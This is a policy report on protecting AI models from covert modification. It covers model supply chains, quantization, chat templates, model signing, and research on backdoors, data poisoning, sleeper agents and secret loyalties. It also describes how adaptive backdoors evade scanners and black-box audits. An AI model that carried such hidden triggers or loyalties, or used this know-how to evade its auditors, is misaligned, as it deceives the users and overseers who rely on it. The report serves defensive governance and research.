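# Governance options for protecting AI models against covert modification

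## How models are changed after training, and when a change is covert

A developer trains an AI model and publishes it as files. Other people compress it, adapt it and upload their own versions, and companies build products on whichever version suits them. Any of these parties can change how the model behaves. Most changes are ordinary and useful, and the people who make them describe them openly. A covert modification is a change to a model, or to the files shipped with it, that alters the model's behavior and is hidden from those who rely on it. Governments, developers and hosting platforms can try to prevent, detect or trace such changes through measures such as cryptographic signatures on releases, records of a model's origins, hardware proofs of what a server runs, and legal duties. How much each measure helps depends on the stage of the model's life at which the change happens.

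### What a model consists of

A model's weights are the learned numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. A large language model has billions of them. During training, a program repeatedly runs the model on a huge quantity of text, measures the error in its predictions and adjusts the weights to reduce that error. The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry project under the standards body OASIS, points out in *Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain* (2025) that a model's knowledge is spread across its weights rather than stored in any particular memory location. A reviewer therefore cannot find a planted behavior by looking for a line of code.

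A model's weights need other files to work. A tokenizer cuts text into tokens, the numbered fragments that the model processes. A chat template is a short program that turns a conversation into one long sequence of tokens, with markers showing where each speaker begins and ends. *Chat templates*, part of the official documentation of Hugging Face, the largest model hub, explains that a chat model only continues such a sequence and performs drastically worse with the wrong markers. Some models also come with loader code because their designs are too unusual to describe in a standard configuration file. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) found custom code in 36,697 of 2,107,935 Hugging Face repositories, or 1.74%.

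### From developer to user

Qwen, the model family of the Chinese company Alibaba, has more derived copies on Hugging Face than any other family, which makes it convenient to follow. Its models are open-weight, so anyone may download and run them, and usually alter them.

A model can first be altered during training, inside the developer. The Coalition for Secure AI describes at least three stages for a typical language model: initial training on a very large body of text, fine-tuning for particular tasks, and deployment. Different teams usually handle these stages, and the model is kept in storage between them. The researchers who choose the data, the engineers who run the training jobs and anyone with write access to the storage can all affect the weights. Outsiders can too, since much of the text comes from the public internet. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) rates poisoned training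 data as the main route of attack. Insiders who can read the developer's data filters and access the smaller datasets used in later training are much more likely to succeed than outsiders, who cannot control whether the text they plant on the web gets through those filters.

The developer then uploads the files to a hub such as Hugging Face, which reported 13 million users and more than 2 million public models (Hugging Face, 2026). Control over the files now depends on control over an account and a download path. Siddiq and colleagues describe three ways for an attacker to get altered loader code to users: re-uploading a changed copy under another account, hijacking the original account, and tampering with the files in transit or in a cache. Attackers can deliver altered versions of the other files in the same ways. Loader code differs from those files in that it runs on the user's own machine.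 The user normally has to permit this, but a flaw listed in GitLab's advisory database let a model's configuration bypass that permission until a later version fixed it.

Developers also cannot recall a model's weights after releasing them. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI models. When an April 2025 update made GPT-4o excessively flattering, OpenAI restored the previous version, which it could do because it served the model from its own machines. It cannot do this with gpt-oss-120b, because other people have copies of the weights.

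Many people cannot run the published files as they are, because 27 billion weights at 16 bits each take up about 54 gigabytes, more than most consumer graphics cards hold. Quantization stores the weights at lower precision. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) examines formats in which the converter divides the weights into small blocks, sets a scale for each block and replaces each weight with a whole number that, multiplied by the scale, comes close to the original. With a scale of 0.1, a weight of 0.7312 is stored as 7 and read back as 0.7. At four bits per weight, the file shrinks to somewhat more than a quarter of its original size.

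Usually a third party does this work. The converter chooses the tokenizer, the chat template, how many bits to use for each part of the model, and often some calibration text to guide the rounding. The converter then commonly packs everything into a single file in a format called GGUF. This gives the converter control over the weights and most of the accompanying files at once. Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, counted over 1.8 million GGUF files in about 180,000 repositories on Hugging Face in April 2026.

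A large share of users depends on intermediaries that repackage models. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, found that three groups that mainly repackage other developers' models accounted for over 22% of recent downloads. Among the most popular models, quantized ones rose from 3.8% of downloads in 2024 to 12.2% in 2025. Copies can get more downloads than the original. *Darwin Family* (2026) lists about 33,000 downloads of one model family's official files and about 63,600 of versions from other accounts.

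A company that wants a model to draft insurance letters might fine-tune it, which means continuing its training on a modest set of the company's own examples. Full fine-tuning can change every weight. Training an adapter, a small add-on that leaves the original weights unchanged, takes less computing. *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further* (2026) explains that an adapter modifies the effect of a weight matrix (a rectangular table of weights) by adding the product of two much thinner matrices. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix holds about 16.8 million weights, while an adapter of width 32 for it holds about 262,000. The company can ship the adapter as a separate file or merge it by permanently adding the product to the original weights. After a merge, a downloader receives only the new weights and has no separate adapter file to inspect.

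Fine-tuning can remove behavior as well as add it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), fewer than 100 examples can be enough to reverse a model's safeguards.

There are too many derived copies for any developer to track. The dataset *hf derivatives monthly* lists 134,553 for Qwen, including 94,320 adapters, 28,908 fine-tuned models and 9,564 quantized ones. Constellation Research quotes an August 2026 Hugging Face report that gives a total of 151,448, with some 180 to 210 new repositories a day. Alibaba's own figure, in Fortune (2026), is above 300,000. The total evidently depends on the source and its counting method.

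Finally, the company or a cloud provider it pays runs the model on servers and sells access. Users get answers but not the model's files. The operator can substitute a smaller quantized copy, a newer fine-tune or another model. It also controls the filters on inputs and outputs and the documents that accompany each question. The Coalition for Secure AI warns that anyone who takes over the filters could bypass them for chosen users or queries. These filters are not files shipped with a model, so tampering with them is not strictly covert modification, though a user would hardly notice the difference.

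### Integrity, sabotage and subversion

Information security traditionally aims to protect confidentiality, integrity and availability. Banerjee and Aarne apply these aims to AI. Stealing a model's weights breaches confidentiality, planting a backdoor (hidden behavior that appears only when a particular trigger or situation occurs) breaches integrity, and knocking out a data center with a flood of traffic breaches availability. In their view, companies already have a commercial reason to protect availability, because outages lose money immediately, and confidentiality at least has a framework from the research organization RAND, but integrity has nothing comparable. This gap matters more for open-weight models, because the developer has deliberately given up the confidentiality of the weights and the existence of thousands of copies makes availability a minor worry.

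Banerjee and Aarne distinguish two kinds of attack on a model's integrity. Sabotage makes the model worse, for example less capable or slower, and subversion makes it serve the attacker's ends. Sabotage is fairly easy to notice because ordinary benchmarks measure what it damages. Subversion ranges from a general political slant, which repeated questions on the subject will reveal, through backdoors, to secret loyalties. A secret loyalty is an undisclosed disposition, deliberately trained into a model, to advance a particular actor's interests. The same kind of poisoned data may produce either a backdoor or a secret loyalty. Banerjee and Aarne attribute the difference mostly to how capable the model is, since a weak model reacts to a trigger, whereas a strong one could plan on its hidden principal's behalf. They judged that the models of the time could not yet do this and expected the limit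 to be temporary.

### Hard cases for the definition

To count as covert, a modification must affect the model's behavior and be unknown to someone who relies on the model. Some cases only partly meet these conditions.

Whether a change to a model is covert depends on the audience. Casper and colleagues note that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable safeguards. If the uploader says so on the model's page, the change is not covert for people who download it there. It may still be dangerous, and the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) notes that one such version can reach many users, but the danger is misuse by people who know what they are getting. If a company builds a homework helper on that model and tells nobody, the change is covert for the parents and children who use it. Disclosure can also become less informative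 as models are adapted. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), a study of 1.86 million models, found that model cards, the descriptions that accompany uploads, tend to get shorter and more formulaic from parent to derived copy.

It is better to count an undisclosed bug fix as a covert modification, though a mild one that a line in a change log would fully remedy. Suppose a developer finds an error in its chat template and replaces the file without telling anyone. The developer means no harm, but the model's behavior has changed, and a hospital that tested last month's version is now running one it has not tested. Whether the change counts as covert should not depend on whether the developer meant to hide it, because the hospital cannot observe intent and cannot tell an undisclosed repair from an undisclosed attack. Intent can still be used to decide who deserves a penalty.

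The definition covers changes that someone makes secretly without the developer noticing. In 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator planted text in public code repositories that then went into the training of DeepSeek R1, a Chinese open-weight model. According to Banerjee and Aarne, this allowed users to bypass the model's guardrails. The developer published exactly the weights it had trained, and there was no earlier, clean version. The case still meets the definition because someone secretly acted to change how the model would behave and deceived the developer. A bias that comes from ordinary web text is a defect rather than a covert modification if nobody planted it.

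A secret backdoor is a covert modification even if the developer's own leadership ordered it. A definition limited to unauthorized changes would miss this case, because the chief executive's order would count as authorization. Banerjee and Aarne define integrity as freedom from "secret or unauthorized modifications", so a secret change breaches integrity no matter who approved it. They single out executives as a risk because senior leaders can often override security controls, explain unusual access as a business need, and influence the internal reviews that might catch them.

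An attack counts as a covert modification only if it changes the model's behavior, whichever file the attacker edits. Malware attached to a model file can steal passwords when a user loads the file, while leaving the weights and the model's answers unchanged. This is an attack on the user's computer, so it falls outside the definition. An altered chat template also leaves the weights unchanged, but Fogel and colleagues showed that it can change a model's answers on its own, so it is a covert modification.

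### Hashes, signatures and four separate questions

The simplest tool for detecting hidden changes is the hash, a short fingerprint that a fixed procedure computes from a file. Under SHA-256, a common procedure, the sentence "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog" has a hash that begins with d7a8fbb3. Changing "dog" to "cog" alters a single byte, and the hash then begins with e4c4d8f3. A one-byte change to a file of model weights also changes its hash, however large the file is. Nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same SHA-256 hash, so a user who has the right hash can check a download from any source.

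The user must get that hash from a safe source, though, because an intruder who replaces a file can also replace the hash printed beside it. Public-key signatures address this problem. The publisher computes a signature over the hash with a private key, which it keeps secret, and gives out a matching public key. Anyone can check the signature with the public key, but only someone with the private key can produce a valid signature.

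These tools answer some questions and not others, and discussions of AI security often run the questions together:

- Integrity: are these the published bytes?
- Authenticity: who published them?
- Provenance: how did they come about, from which data and earlier models, and by which steps?
- Safety: how does the model behave?

Quantization shows how far apart the answers can lie. An honest conversion changes every hash just as thoroughly as tampering does, so the original developer's hash is useless for checking the copy. The converter can sign the new file. As Liu and Tsai argue, though, a cheating converter can sign a backdoored copy just as validly, and the signature shows where the copy came from but not that it is faithful to the original. (They call this "provenance"; in the terms above it is authenticity.)

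Establishing a model's provenance requires information that many publishers do not release. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes open-weight from open-source models because developers of open-weight models often release neither the training code nor the data. Longpre and colleagues found that the share of downloads going to models with disclosed, available training data fell from 79.3% in 2022 to about 39% in 2025.

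Applied to the hard cases, the questions come out as follows.

| Case | Do the bytes match the developer's release? | Is the developer's signature valid? | Would a complete, honest record show the change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openly labeled removal of safety training by a third party | No | No, though the third party may sign | Yes |
| Silent bug fix by the developer | They match the new release, not the old one | Yes, if the developer signs again | Yes |
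| Poisoned dataset that nobody noticed | Yes | Yes | It would list the data source, not the poison |
| Backdoor ordered by the developer's leadership | Yes | Yes | Yes, but those who ordered it may control the record |
| Malware added to a re-uploaded copy | The weights do, the whole package does not | Not for the package | Yes |

None of these columns shows whether a model is safe. The poisoned model and the one with the leadership's backdoor both have the right hash and a valid signature, while a file of unknown origin may be harmless. Someone has to examine the model itself to find out how it behaves, and a backdoor can stay inactive throughout that examination.

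## What testing can reveal about a tampered model

Records of a model's origin take effort to keep and don't show how the model behaves, so a government or model hub might instead test every model before people rely on it. Testing doesn't need the uploader's cooperation, and it could catch a backdoor that the developer's own leadership had ordered and signed. But testing can replace records only if tampering shows in a model's behavior, testers can trigger that behavior without knowing what they are looking for, and the tests are cheap enough to run on a couple of million models.

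A covert modification changes behavior by definition, but the change may appear only in circumstances that an ordinary test never creates.

### Models that behave normally until triggered

Very little poisoned data is needed to produce a model that behaves normally until it sees a certain phrase, according to a joint study by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. Each model's training data contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, meant to make it write gibberish whenever the phrase appeared. A hundred documents were too few, but with 250, models of every size wrote gibberish after the phrase and coherent text otherwise.

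In this study, 250 poisoned documents were enough to compromise both the smallest and the largest models, even though the largest trained on more than 20 times as much clean text. Researchers had previously assumed that an attacker must control a fixed share of the training data, which would make large models harder to poison. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for a 600-million-weight model and 0.00016% for a 13-billion-weight one. The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share when the researchers fine-tuned an existing model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to comply with harmful requests after a trigger.

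Gibberish is a crude effect, and 13 billion weights is far fewer than the 671 billion of DeepSeek-V3, a large Chinese open-weight model. Banerjee and Aarne take the result to suggest that a small number of samples can poison models of any size, but the experiment did not show that. The experiment does show that a backdoored model can seem normal in ordinary use, since someone running standard benchmarks has almost no chance of typing an arbitrary trigger phrase by accident. *Sleeper agents* are models that behave well under evaluation and switch to harmful behavior in a particular context, and *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) notes that this trigger can be as ordinary as the current year appearing in the model's instructions.

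### Searching for an unknown trigger

The trading firm Jane Street ran a public contest to find backdoors it had planted in three copies of DeepSeek-V3. Contestants had the complete weights and could inspect the models' activations, the intermediate values a model computes while processing text. One contestant's write-up, *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, describes setting up an automated assistant to send the models varied prompts, which did not work. In another contestant's write-up, *Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs*, prompting also failed, but the contestant cracked some of the models by analyzing their internals.

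*My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge* reports that the official trigger for one model was a starting board for the Game of Life, a mathematical simulation played on a grid. Jane Street also reported false positives, such as German text from one of the models, that were not backdoors it had planted, so a tester who finds strange behavior still has to work out whether someone put it there.

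Testers who know a model's bad behavior in advance may still be unable to find what triggers it. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to find the trigger for a known behavior, considering only triggers with a meaning, such as a statement that the year is 2028. They succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

A secret loyalty is harder to search for than a simple backdoor, because neither the trigger nor the response has to be a fixed piece of text. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) tested whether auditors could detect a loyalty to a particular politician in versions of Qwen-2.5 with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion weights. The loyalty was narrow, meaning it appeared only under specific conditions. The auditors, who started with different amounts of knowledge, could talk to the models but not examine their weights (a "black-box" audit). They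 used five scripted techniques, including direct questions and half-written answers for the model to complete, and collected 30 responses per technique for each model and level of knowledge.

| What the auditor knew | Detection rate with scripted techniques |
|---|---|
| Models can have hidden objectives | 0% |
| Models can have secret loyalties | 0% |
| The above, plus the condition that activates this loyalty | 0% |
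| That secret loyalties exist, plus whom this one favors | 0% to 17%, depending on model and technique |

The samples are small, so finding no detections in 30 attempts with a technique is compatible with a true detection rate of up to about 10%. Still, the same result recurred across all the techniques and model sizes, and an automated auditing agent called Petri did no better when it did not know the politician's name.

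When Petri had both the name and the activating condition, the loyal behavior appeared in 40% to 50% of its audits. But by then the agent was checking a specific accusation, and the check was unreliable. The unmodified 1.5-billion-weight model gave loyal-looking responses in 70% of its audits, more often than the tampered version, so a regulator who relied on such a test could accuse an innocent developer.

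Inspecting the training data worked better. Lamerton and Roger had another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, rate how concerning 100 randomly chosen training conversations were. When 12.5% of the data was poisoned, 5 of the 7 conversations that received the highest rating were poisoned, compared with 3 of 5 at 6.25% and 1 of 3 at 3.125%. Any of these results would justify a closer look at the dataset, but many poisoned conversations must have received lower ratings, since a sample of 100 at 12.5% should contain about 12. At the 0.00016% in the experiment by Souly and colleagues, a random sample of 100 would almost certainly contain no poison. Lamerton and Roger also warn that more sophisticated attackers may be able to craft data that passes such monitoring. The method also requires access to the training data, which people who download a model usually don't have.

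### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Better tests might close some of these gaps, but there is a theoretical limit to what they can do. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, consider a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company wants to keep a secret key that lets it get any application approved by altering it slightly, perhaps in the last digits of the amount requested. The backdoor is undetectable, in the paper's sense, if no efficient algorithm can distinguish the resulting model from an honestly trained one. An algorithm counts as efficient if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the problem, which rules out trying every possible key.

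"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" proves two main results, one of which concerns testers who can only submit inputs and see the answers. A dishonest trainer can add a backdoor to any classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories). This hidden mechanism responds only to inputs carrying a valid digital signature, and finding such an input without the key is as hard as forging a signature. The proof assumes that one-way functions (easy to compute but infeasible to reverse) exist, as does most of modern cryptography. Access to the model's weights might reveal the backdoor but would not help a tester find an input that triggers it.

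The other result is that, for certain simple networks, even testers who have everything, including the weights and the training data, cannot tell whether the model has a backdoor. The proof assumes that some problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard to solve. Several encryption schemes designed to withstand quantum computers rely on the same assumption. The trainer can plant the backdoor by tampering only with the random numbers used in training, while following the prescribed procedure on the prescribed data. The bank could therefore demand proof that the company ran the right program on the right data and still receive a backdoored model, unless it also checked where the random numbers came from.

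This stronger result applies to classifiers with a single hidden layer whose first set of weights is drawn at random and then kept fixed. A language model has many layers and training adjusts them all, so the result does not establish that today's language models can contain backdoors that someone with the weights could not detect. Goldwasser and colleagues call the result a proof of concept and leave open whether such a backdoor would survive further training.

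A newer theoretical result favors the tester. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers backdoors that an attacker installs solely by supplying training examples with chosen responses. Such an attack works only if the model learns the rule that separates triggers from other inputs. If ordinary training can teach the model that rule, a defender with a similar set of examples can learn it the same way.

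Kaneko tested this on four language models of 7 to 9 billion weights. When the secret rule was learnable, the attackers' models followed it with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defenders recovered it with 85% to 93% accuracy. Neither side did better than guessing when the rule was designed to be hard to learn.

However, the defender needs labeled examples of the trigger. These may come from deliberate attempts to attack the model or from an investigation after something has gone wrong, but a tester examining a new upload does not usually have them. Kaneko's result also does not cover attackers who write a backdoor directly into the weights. He cites a 2024 construction by Draguns and colleagues that does this in a transformer, the type of network behind current language models. The guarantee is therefore weakest against a dishonest converter or an insider with access to the stored model, who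 can edit the weights directly, unlike someone who plants text on the web.

### Scanners for weights and adapters

Most attackers will probably use something simpler than a cryptographic backdoor, and scanners published in 2026 can find many of the simpler kinds. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi et al., 2026) presents a Microsoft scanner that needs the model's files but no knowledge of the trigger or its effect. It relies on the fact that backdoored models tend to memorize the examples from which they learned the backdoor. The scanner gives the model only the template text that normally precedes a user's message and generates 510 continuations with different settings. Some of these continuations reproduce training examples. The scanner then extracts fragments that recur across the continuations and tries them in front of ordinary prompts.

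When a prompt contains a real trigger, the model tends to process the trigger almost separately from the rest of the prompt and to give answers that are less varied and sharply different from its usual ones. The scanner ranks the fragments by these signs. Part of a trigger is often enough to activate the backdoor, so the scanner does not have to recover the trigger exactly. In a model with 270 million weights, a single token from a five-token trigger worked about half the time.

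*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner flagged 36 of 41 models poisoned with fixed-response backdoors and none of 13 clean models. The scanner also reconstructed a working trigger for most, but not all, of six models trained to write insecure code, where the harmful output varies. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) acknowledges that the method may miss other types of backdoor and recommends it as one part of a broader defense.

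Relying on memorization is also a weakness. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) looked for memorized examples in their own backdoored model and found only weak evidence of them.

Testing an adapter can take less computation, since an adapter file contains only the change to the original model. Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, reduce each adapter to 20 numbers that summarize its effect on the model's attention layers. A simple statistical classifier trained on these numbers correctly sorted every adapter in an unseen test set, for three models of 2 to 3 billion weights. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) also reports perfect separation of backdoored from clean adapters, using little more than the size of each adapter's changes,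 but only within a single collection of test adapters. Neither method requires running the model or guessing a trigger. Both need a separate adapter file, however, so they cannot be used once someone has merged the adapter into the weights, and they would not detect an altered chat template.

Attackers can also learn how a scanner works and adapt to it, so a scanner's success against attackers who don't try to hide is weak evidence that it will catch those who do. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a method that used only the weights of two small models to recover part of the trigger in 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors. Against an attacker who knew the method and adapted to it, it succeeded in 0 of 16 cases, and evading it did not make the backdoor any less reliable. Some of those models still contained traces of the trigger, so a better scanner might find them,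 at least until attackers adapt again.

### Comparing a suspect model with a clean one

Detection gets easier if the tester has a model known to be clean. Haselhorst and colleagues fine-tune the clean model until its activations match the suspect model's on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts do not set off the hidden behavior, so the clean model learns to imitate everything except that behavior. They then run both models on other prompts and look for any where the activations still differ.

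They tested this on backdoored models made by other researchers, ranking 518 groups of prompts by how strongly the two models disagreed. They scored each ranking on a scale where 1 means the groups most closely related to the backdoor all come first. The rankings scored 0.88 and 0.91 for two models with safeguards that a secret suffix could switch off, while a random order would score about 0.31. The method had more difficulty with a sleeper agent, scoring 0.40, compared with 0.17 for a random order.

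These scores depend on having prompts near the trigger. The researchers specified a few groups of such prompts by hand, on the reasonable but untested assumption that any large collection would contain similar ones. The method also produces a list for a person to review, rather than a decision about whether the model was tampered with.

The clean model can come from a different family, but somebody has to know that it is clean. For a derived copy, the obvious choice is the original model. Comparing the two helps find what a converter or fine-tuner added, but if the original already contained the backdoor, both models would have it and the comparison would show little or no difference.

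### Costs and false alarms on a hub

Roughly 200 new copies of Qwen models appear on Hugging Face each day, so Microsoft's scanner would have to generate about 102,000 texts a day for this one family before examining any fragments. A large platform could probably do this for small models. It could also start with the most popular uploads, since a few groups that repackage models account for a large share of downloads. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues consider it impractical to screen thousands of adapters by running them, so they examine only the weights.

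False alarms may be a bigger obstacle than computing costs. The test produced no false alarms, but it included only 13 clean models, so the result is compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to about 20%. Suppose the rate is only 1%, one model in a thousand has a backdoor, and the scanner finds 88% of backdoors. Among 100,000 models, it would correctly flag 88 and wrongly flag 999. An analyst would have to investigate more than a thousand models, over nine in ten of them harmless, and the uploaders of the harmless ones would have reason to complain if the platform blocked their models in the meantime.

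Existing malware scans do not detect poisoned weights, because they look for malicious code in a model's files and poisoned weights contain none. People who use a model through a hosted service do not have its files, so they cannot run these scans and can only apply statistical tests to the model's answers.

### Using tests and records together

Testing is worth doing even though it cannot certify that a model is clean. It is the only way to find a problem in a model whose records are in order, such as one that a developer unknowingly trained on poisoned data. But a regulator should not accept a clean scan in place of a record of origin. A clean scan means only that particular methods found nothing, and attackers can practice against a fixed test that every model must pass.

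A test result applies only to the files tested. If a platform records their hashes with the result, a user can check whether a download matches the tested files. Otherwise, an attacker could upload an altered copy under a similar name and benefit from the original's good result. Provenance records can also identify the original, so testers know which model to compare a copy with.

Records can also make it easier to search for a secret loyalty. Lamerton and Roger suggest testing combinations of possible beneficiaries and activating conditions, but note that trying them all would be prohibitively expensive. With 100 beneficiaries, 50 conditions and 20 conversations per combination, a single model would need 100,000 conversations. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* argues that defenders can use the fact that a secret loyalty must favor someone in particular. If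 the records show who trained or altered the model, auditors can start with the people and organizations those parties might want to benefit. Developers that keep their training data can also have it checked. Those that log their random numbers and can show where they came from make it harder to hide the kind of tampering that Goldwasser and colleagues describe.

A test that finds a backdoor does not usually reveal who put it there or which other models have it. Casper and colleagues point out that open-weight models often pass through many hands in several countries, which makes it difficult to hold anyone accountable for harm. A record of each step would narrow down when the backdoor was added. With lineage records, the platform could identify which derived copies to examine next and whose users to warn.

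## Signed releases

A signed release is the simplest record a developer can attach to a model. The signature ties the hashes of all the model's files to a named identity. The industry standard for model signing, published in 2025, covers the files as one unit. Many of the weaknesses of signing arise because users still have to find out whose signature to expect.

### How model signing works

Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues (2025), in *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*, announced the first stable version of a signing tool in April 2025 on behalf of the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group. In June, Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, set out its signature format as a standard that other tools can implement. Signing and checking a model takes five steps:

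1. The publisher's tool computes a hash of every file in the model's folder, including the weights, configuration, tokenizer and chat template.
2. The tool writes a manifest, which lists the path and hash of each file.
3. The publisher signs the manifest.
4. The publisher uploads the signed manifest as a separate file beside the model, so no model format has to change.
5. Before loading the model, the user's tool checks the signature, hashes the files again and compares the results with the manifest. A single difference makes the whole check fail.

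Signing each file separately would be simpler but weaker. As Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) points out, users could then mix files that the publisher never released together, such as new weights with an old chat template, and every signature would still be valid. Signing only the weights is weaker still, because it leaves the chat template open to tampering. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) notes that publishers on open hubs often treat templates as editable code and leave them unsigned. The paper's attack works under such partial signing but fails if the publisher signs the whole release and the user verifies all of it when running the model.

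Maruseac and colleagues recommend checking the signature whenever someone uploads the model to a hub, chooses it for an application or uses it to build another model. In *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) adds a check just before software loads the model from disk, because someone could alter the files after the download. None of these checks works on a quantized copy, because quantization changes the hashes.

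### Keys, certificates and logins

The OMS format lets publishers choose how they sign. The oldest way is to create a pair of keys and keep the private one for years. Red Hat, for example, signs a packaged version of IBM's Granite model with the same product key it uses for other software. The publisher has to guard the private key, and users have to obtain the genuine public key.

Publishers often manage keys badly. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (Schorlemmer, Kalu and colleagues, 2024) examines signatures on Maven Central, the main repository for Java packages. Only 72.9% of the signatures from 2023 were valid. Another 15.0% relied on an expired key, and the researchers could not find the public key for 7.3%.

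In a certificate chain, a certificate authority signs a statement that a public key belongs to a publisher. Users need to trust only the authority, and web browsers check a bank's site the same way. A company can run its own authority for its staff. It can also sign its own certificate, but then no one else confirms that the key belongs to it.

Sigstore, an open-source project, offers a third way that it calls keyless signing, although it does use a key that exists for only a few minutes. The developer logs in with an existing account, such as a Google or GitHub account, and the login provider issues a token confirming the login. Sigstore's certificate authority checks the token and issues a certificate that links a newly created key to the account. The certificate lasts about ten minutes, according to the security vendor Evertrust. The tool signs the manifest and then discards the private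 key.

Sigstore records the certificate and signature in transparency logs, which are public, append-only records where anyone can detect later deletions or changes. The log entry shows when the developer signed, so a user can confirm years later that the certificate was valid at the time. An automated training job can sign with its own identity, as Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* recommends, so the signature shows which job produced the model.

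| Method | What the user must know beforehand | What an attacker needs to sign as the publisher |
|---|---|---|
| Long-lived key | The publisher's public key | The private key |
| Certificate chain | The authority's certificate and the publisher's name | The private key, or a false certificate from the authority |
| Sigstore's keyless signing | The publisher's account and login provider | The account or automated job, its login provider, or Sigstore's certificate authority |

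### One model, four kinds of tampering

IBM, for example, signs every Granite 4.0 model it publishes on Hugging Face. A hospital that wants to run one of these models can verify its signature first. IBM instructs users to expect the address Granite.Preview@ibm.com and IBM's own login provider.

If an intruder changes one byte of the signed weights on the server from which a hospital downloads the model, the new hash does not match the manifest and verification fails. When Red Hat deleted the configuration file from an earlier Granite model, the verification tool reported "Signature mismatch". The hospital should not load files that fail verification, but it cannot conclude that anyone attacked it, because an incomplete download or an extra file also causes a failure. IBM asks users to rule out both before they run the check.

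Suppose an attacker edits the model's chat template, uploads the altered model under an account name one letter away from IBM's, and signs it with a personal account. The signature is valid, so the result depends on which identity the hospital tells the verification tool to expect. Verification fails if the hospital enters IBM's address and login provider. If the hospital instead copies the address from the attacker's page, verification succeeds but confirms only that the model came from the attacker.

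Sigstore's *The Importance of Verification* advises publishers to state their signing identity in a prominent place that only trusted people can edit. The Python Software Foundation does this with a table of its release managers' email addresses. An attacker could still upload an altered model without a signature, and a hospital that accepts unsigned models would get no warning.

An intruder who steals IBM's signing key or takes over its build system can sign a backdoored model as IBM, and verification will succeed even though the hospital entered the right identity. The hospital can conclude that someone with control of IBM's signing identity signed the files, but not that IBM meant to release them.

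Something similar happened in 2020 to customers of the software company SolarWinds. According to DevOps Daily's *Artifact Signing with Sigstore*, attackers broke into the build system and put malware into updates, which went out with valid signatures. CoSAI instead cites this as a case of a leaked signing key. Short-lived keys would not have prevented an attack on the build system, but they do make a copied key useless within minutes, so an intruder has to take over an account or a machine instead. With Sigstore, IBM could notice an unfamiliar signature in the log, but if the intruder swaps the files just before IBM's usual signing step, the log contains only the entry IBM expects.

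If someone plants a backdoor through the training data and IBM signs the resulting model without noticing, verification still succeeds, as it should, because the files are the ones IBM released. The hospital learns that it has the same model as everyone else who verified that release, but not how the model behaves. This helps if a researcher later finds the backdoor and publishes the hashes of the affected files.

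Signing a model early leaves less time for someone to tamper with it before it is signed. CoSAI recommends signing once when training ends and again at publication. If an insider altered the stored weights in between, the two manifests would list different hashes. Comparing them would not reveal poisoning that occurred during training, because both signed versions would contain it.

### Who signs models

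NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* reports that the company has signed all the models it publishes in its NGC catalog since March 2025. IBM still labels its signing of Granite models experimental. Kaggle, Google's platform for sharing datasets and models, has tried signing models automatically when users upload them. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes this as a prototype in which the hub obtains a certificate in the uploader's name, without any extra steps from the uploader. With this design, an intruder who controlled the hub could sign in any uploader's name.

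Schorlemmer and colleagues counted signatures on Hugging Face commits, the changes recorded in a repository's history. In 2023 developers signed about 1,240 of 2.02 million commits, and Hugging Face's site marked only 296 of those signatures as valid. These figures are older than the OMS format and cover a weaker kind of signature, since one repository can mix signed and unsigned commits. They still show how few people sign when nothing prompts them to.

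Among the other registries, Maven Central requires signatures, and 97.1% of its files from 2023 had one. Docker Hub, which distributes packaged software known as containers, offers a convenient signing tool but does not require developers to use it. Only 1.0% of its releases had signatures, though all of those were valid. Better tools therefore seem to make signatures more reliable without making them common. News of major attacks, including the one on SolarWinds, had no discernible effect on signing in any registry. The gap between Maven Central and Docker Hub is very large, but with only four registries to compare, other differences between them may explain part of it.

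### Signatures that nobody checks

A signature protects nobody directly unless someone checks it, according to Sigstore's own documentation. Gaynor's *Signatures are like backups* lists some signs that a signing system's designers neglected verification: the documentation covers signing at length but hardly mentions checking, and the checking tools are too cumbersome for real use.

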